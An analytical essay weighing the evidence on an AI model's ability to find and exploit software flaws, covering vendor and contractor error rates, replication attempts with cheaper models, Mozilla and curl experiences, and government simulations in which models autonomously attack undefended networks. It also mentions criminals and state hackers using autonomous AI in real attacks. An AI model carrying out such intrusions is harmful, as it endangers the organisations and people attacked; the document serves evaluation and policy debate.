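Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws. Over 99% of these were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them and instead reported a check by outside contractors, who had reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. "If these results hold", Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

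The 198 reports were not a random sample, because the contractors' job was to check the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. If the sample had been random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%. If the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own, some of them may simply have accepted it.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the results of a much larger check, covering more than 1,000 open-source projects.

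| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported a flaw of any severity | 23,019 |
| Mythos rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| People then checked it | 1,752 |
| The checkers agreed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The checkers also rated it high or critical | 1,094 |

The checkers therefore confirmed only 62% of the flaws the model had rated as serious. The April measure was stricter, because it counted a flaw that a reviewer moved from critical to high as a disagreement, whereas the May measure counted it as a confirmation. On the April measure the May result would be 62% or lower, so the April figure of 89% did not hold for these projects. Applied to all 6,202 flaws, the April rate would predict about 5,500 serious ones. The May rate predicts about 3,900, which is the estimate Anthropic published. That estimate still supports the claim of "thousands", but it is unclear whether over a thousand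 of the flaws are critical, because the May figures combine critical and high.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was among the first to question the 198 reports. He worked from what Anthropic had published and has no obvious stake in which model does best. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay written with David Lie, he complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel" and did not know how often the model raised false alarms. The May figures partly fill that gap, as 9.4% of the flaws that people checked were not real. But Carlini and colleagues describe a procedure in which a second copy of the model screens the reports before any person sees them, so the rate before screening is probably higher.

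Schneier (2026) was still unhappy in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" without saying what. The totals do contain a small discrepancy. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and had 827 more waiting, for a total of 1,357, but the 1,094 confirmed flaws and the 175 it passed on unchecked add up to only 1,269. The other 88 could be flaws that reviewers rated higher than the model did.

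Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to some of the flaws it could not describe, and promised to reveal the contents of each within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This does not resolve Schneier's complaint, because Anthropic chose which findings to include.

### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

The experiment that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with a mixture of AI models. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in another operating system, OpenBSD.

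Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, not in the model itself. AISLE sells such a system. Fort told Axios that the company's mix of models finds bugs for a fraction of what the leading models' brute-force approach costs (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026).

Someone who hands a model the faulty piece of code has already done most of the searching. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. Cheap models also raise many false alarms. When a reader questioned the result, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. At that rate, the models would flag about 670 of every thousand pieces of code, even if only one had a flaw. Ordinary code might cause fewer false alarms, because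 repaired code closely resembles the faulty original. Fort accepts that the surrounding system has to filter out the false alarms.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder version of the test. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five public models the whole file that contained each flaw, eight times per model. No model gave a completely correct answer in 80 runs, and models named the right part of the file as the main problem in only three. Most of the models did much better when they saw only the faulty part. Semgrep also found that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious code for them. That may be true, but Semgrep has a commercial interest in the finding because it advertises its product as combining language models with a conventional scanner.

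Neither company ran Mythos in these tests, so neither measured how far ahead it was. A model that finds a flaw in 30% of runs has about a 6% chance of missing it in eight straight runs. Anthropic also let Mythos run the software to check possible flaws, and paid for far more attempts. AISLE later described a simple system that found one of the showcased flaws without anyone pointing it to the right code. The two experiments suggest that many models can recognise these flaws, but that public models with a simple prompt rarely found them unaided in April 2026.

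Fort had written that his experiment did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaws by themselves, but others drew stronger conclusions from it. Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that AISLE "was able to replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found" with older, cheaper models, and did not mention that someone had first isolated the relevant code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the author Cal Newport also quoted the experiment, so a policymaker who read all of them would have seen what looked like a consensus but rested on one experiment.

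Semgrep later tested models on a single type of access-control flaw in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, and an older Claude model found 69% more. Mythos was at a disadvantage, because its set-up had it looking for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Even so, the result is evidence that Mythos is not the best choice for every kind of flaw.

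### What people with access found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access and published the most detailed case in Mythos's favour. Mozilla's engineers report in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that one version of Firefox contained fixes for 271 flaws the model had identified. They rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases in April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It also published a small sample of the bug reports months earlier than usual so that other specialists could judge them.

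A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Taking over the browser usually requires a chain of exploits, and Mozilla generally doesn't build these chains to find out which flaws could be used in one. The engineers credit the jump partly to better models and partly to improvements in their own system for directing them, which had already found many flaws with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also saw Mythos repeatedly try and fail to get past a protection they had added earlier.

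The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs "that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, believes that flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla has an interest in making Firefox look secure, but it would gain nothing by exaggerating how many flaws its own engineers had missed.

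Companies that sell security products were also mostly positive about Mythos. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare itself wrote that models usually produce far more speculative findings than solid ones, and that Mythos was a clear improvement. Palo Alto Networks told Axios that it had found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*). About 30% of the findings were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about its products. It used Mythos alongside two other models, so the increase cannot be credited to Mythos alone.

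XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits" but found it weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, warned that leading models are wrong so often that nobody should use their findings without review. These companies depend on Anthropic for access and have products to sell, so their reservations are stronger evidence than their praise.

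Some support came from people without access, such as Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the trusted partners. He had already thought that AI's skill at finding flaws might force a reckoning across the industry and justify a large investment, and he welcomed the money that Anthropic had put into Glasswing.

The least enthusiastic account came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's programme offered him access, but after weeks of delay somebody else ran the model and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The results also included about twenty other bugs, nearly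 all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the hype "was primarily marketing", but added that all modern AI tools are much better at this work than older tools. He has no competing product, though a short list of flaws reflects well on curl.

Mozilla's count of 271 flaws and Stenberg's count of one may differ so much because Firefox is a far larger program than curl, and because other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those fixes had removed the easy flaws, but some hard ones may have remained, since researchers sent Stenberg more suspected problems while he was drafting his post.

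Some of the reported flaws were also easier to check than others. Mozilla's system makes the model write a test that triggers the suspected flaw, so a computer can reject most mistaken reports. The false alarms in curl concerned limitations already described in its documentation, and only people who know the program could tell that these did not count as vulnerabilities. Stenberg cautioned that he had seen results for only one program. In July he published the model's full report, so other specialists can check his team's decisions.

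### How much better than its predecessors

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed researcher with early access to Mythos, who said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The researcher acknowledged that Mythos finds more bugs with less detailed instructions, so less skilled people can use it. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every one found something worth fixing.

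Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws with any good tool. Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It expected the main gains to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

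In June, Schneier said it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. One of his readers pointed out that he could not know this without the data he was accusing Anthropic of withholding.

A fair test would give Mythos and some older models the same unscanned programs and the same budget, and have specialists rate the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Testing three models on ten programs would cost about $600,000, or 0.6% of the credits set aside for Glasswing, if each search cost as much as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

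The evidence on exploits is much clearer. Anthropic gave two of its models the same known flaws in part of Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Both Fort and Schneier accepted in April that Mythos was unusually good at producing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

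The fifteen benchmarks are less independent of Anthropic than they seem. According to Epoch AI, much of the lead comes from four of them. One is Anthropic's own, Anthropic supported the development of two more, and AISI runs the fourth. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, and the Firefox comparison is consistent with them.

Epoch AI also found that some people who saw no difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 had good reason, because several published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April, so specialists who seemed to disagree about the same model had sometimes tested different versions.

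Even the labs described the change differently. Carlini and colleagues called it "a watershed moment for security", but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, denies in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent results reflect a sudden jump in what models can do. A seven-month lead fits either description, depending on how long seven months seems to the reader.

### Networks with nobody watching

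Finding and exploiting a flaw in one program is a small part of taking over a company's network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack of 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, luck alone would have given Mythos all three successes about 11% of the time. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which is somewhat more informative.

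AISI had tested the early version of Claude Mythos. In May, it reported that the stronger version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 runs and completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. By then, GPT-5.5 was close to the early version. It finished the first attack in 2 of 10 runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 by AISI's later count. Defenders therefore had only a few weeks when Anthropic alone held a model with roughly the early version's ability, although OpenAI also restricted access to its most capable hacking version.

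Since these simulated networks had no defenders, practitioners who doubted that Mythos could attack well-defended ones were not contradicting any published test.

The doubters' position was harder to maintain by December 2026, once OpenAI's Astra models had broken into AISI's better-protected network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the network still had no security team watching it, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

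### Repair time and real attacks

Isaac Evans, the chief executive of Semgrep, told reporters in May that there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Officials in several countries had met banks to discuss Mythos, and the White House was considering rules on how labs release new models. Evans called the model "a real technical advance" but said nobody yet knew enough about its effect in the field to justify such a response. Semgrep profits from interest in AI that finds flaws, though not from the belief that only a restricted model can find them.

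Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official who now works for the security company Halcyon, said that ransomware gangs already complete attacks in under an hour and that most threats don't involve AI. More flaws don't lead to more successful attacks if criminals already have as many ways in as they can use.

Anthropic came to agree with the practitioners about repair. The anonymous researcher with early access had said that organisations struggled to check flaws, rank them and fix them without breaking anything, and that finding them was not the difficulty. In its May update, Anthropic said that checking and patching now limited progress. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about, or 14%, and some had asked it to slow down. Most of the flaws had not yet reached anyone who could fix them, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers, which may explain the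 low number of patches that Schneier found "weird". More than 100 people contributed to Mozilla's fixes, and it finished all 271 before announcing them.

An unpatched flaw does little harm until attackers can find it too. Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days (about four and a half months) between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Maintainers who use the whole period may therefore finish patching at about the time anyone can download a model that can find the flaw.

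Open-weight models caught up, though later than some sceptics had implied. In the summer, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at building exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that K3's successor did about as well as Mythos 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

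Attackers were already using AI before open-weight models had caught up. On May 11, Google said it had detected a major criminal group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. By mid-August, suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in one Asian country, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen sells security services to the US government and argues for more spending on them, so its warnings merit some scepticism. But the attacks that Swiss authorities confirmed also succeeded against real organisations.

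Evans was right in May that there was little evidence from the field, but within three months AI had played a part in serious attacks. None of these cases shows that Mythos itself gave attackers an advantage, and the collapse some people feared in April did not happen. The restricted release may have helped prevent it, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic believed.

### Which danger comes first

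Some of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had accepted the same facts. Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" but wrote in the same post that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem. Both can be true, since a company can exploit a real danger for publicity. He objected mainly to Anthropic deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. He worried most about software that few outsiders examine, such as that in medical devices and factories. He argued that Mythos alone would probably be weakest on such software, but that an attacker who knew the field could supply what it lacked.

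Later in April, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Carlini and colleagues also expected defenders to benefit most in the end, after a difficult transition. The two sides were closer on this than their tone suggested. Schneier wanted independent audits and published error rates, while Anthropic wanted time for its partners to make repairs, and a government could have pursued both.

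Practitioners and officials also work to different deadlines. A security team has to decide what to fix this week, and Kaiser's reminder that most attacks still don't need AI is useful for that decision. A government that wants hospitals to install updates within days has to start long before attacks make it necessary, as the Five Eyes agencies urged in June. Whether Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend or three matters less for that kind of planning. These different deadlines, rather than disagreement about what the model can do, may explain part of the gap that Evans described.
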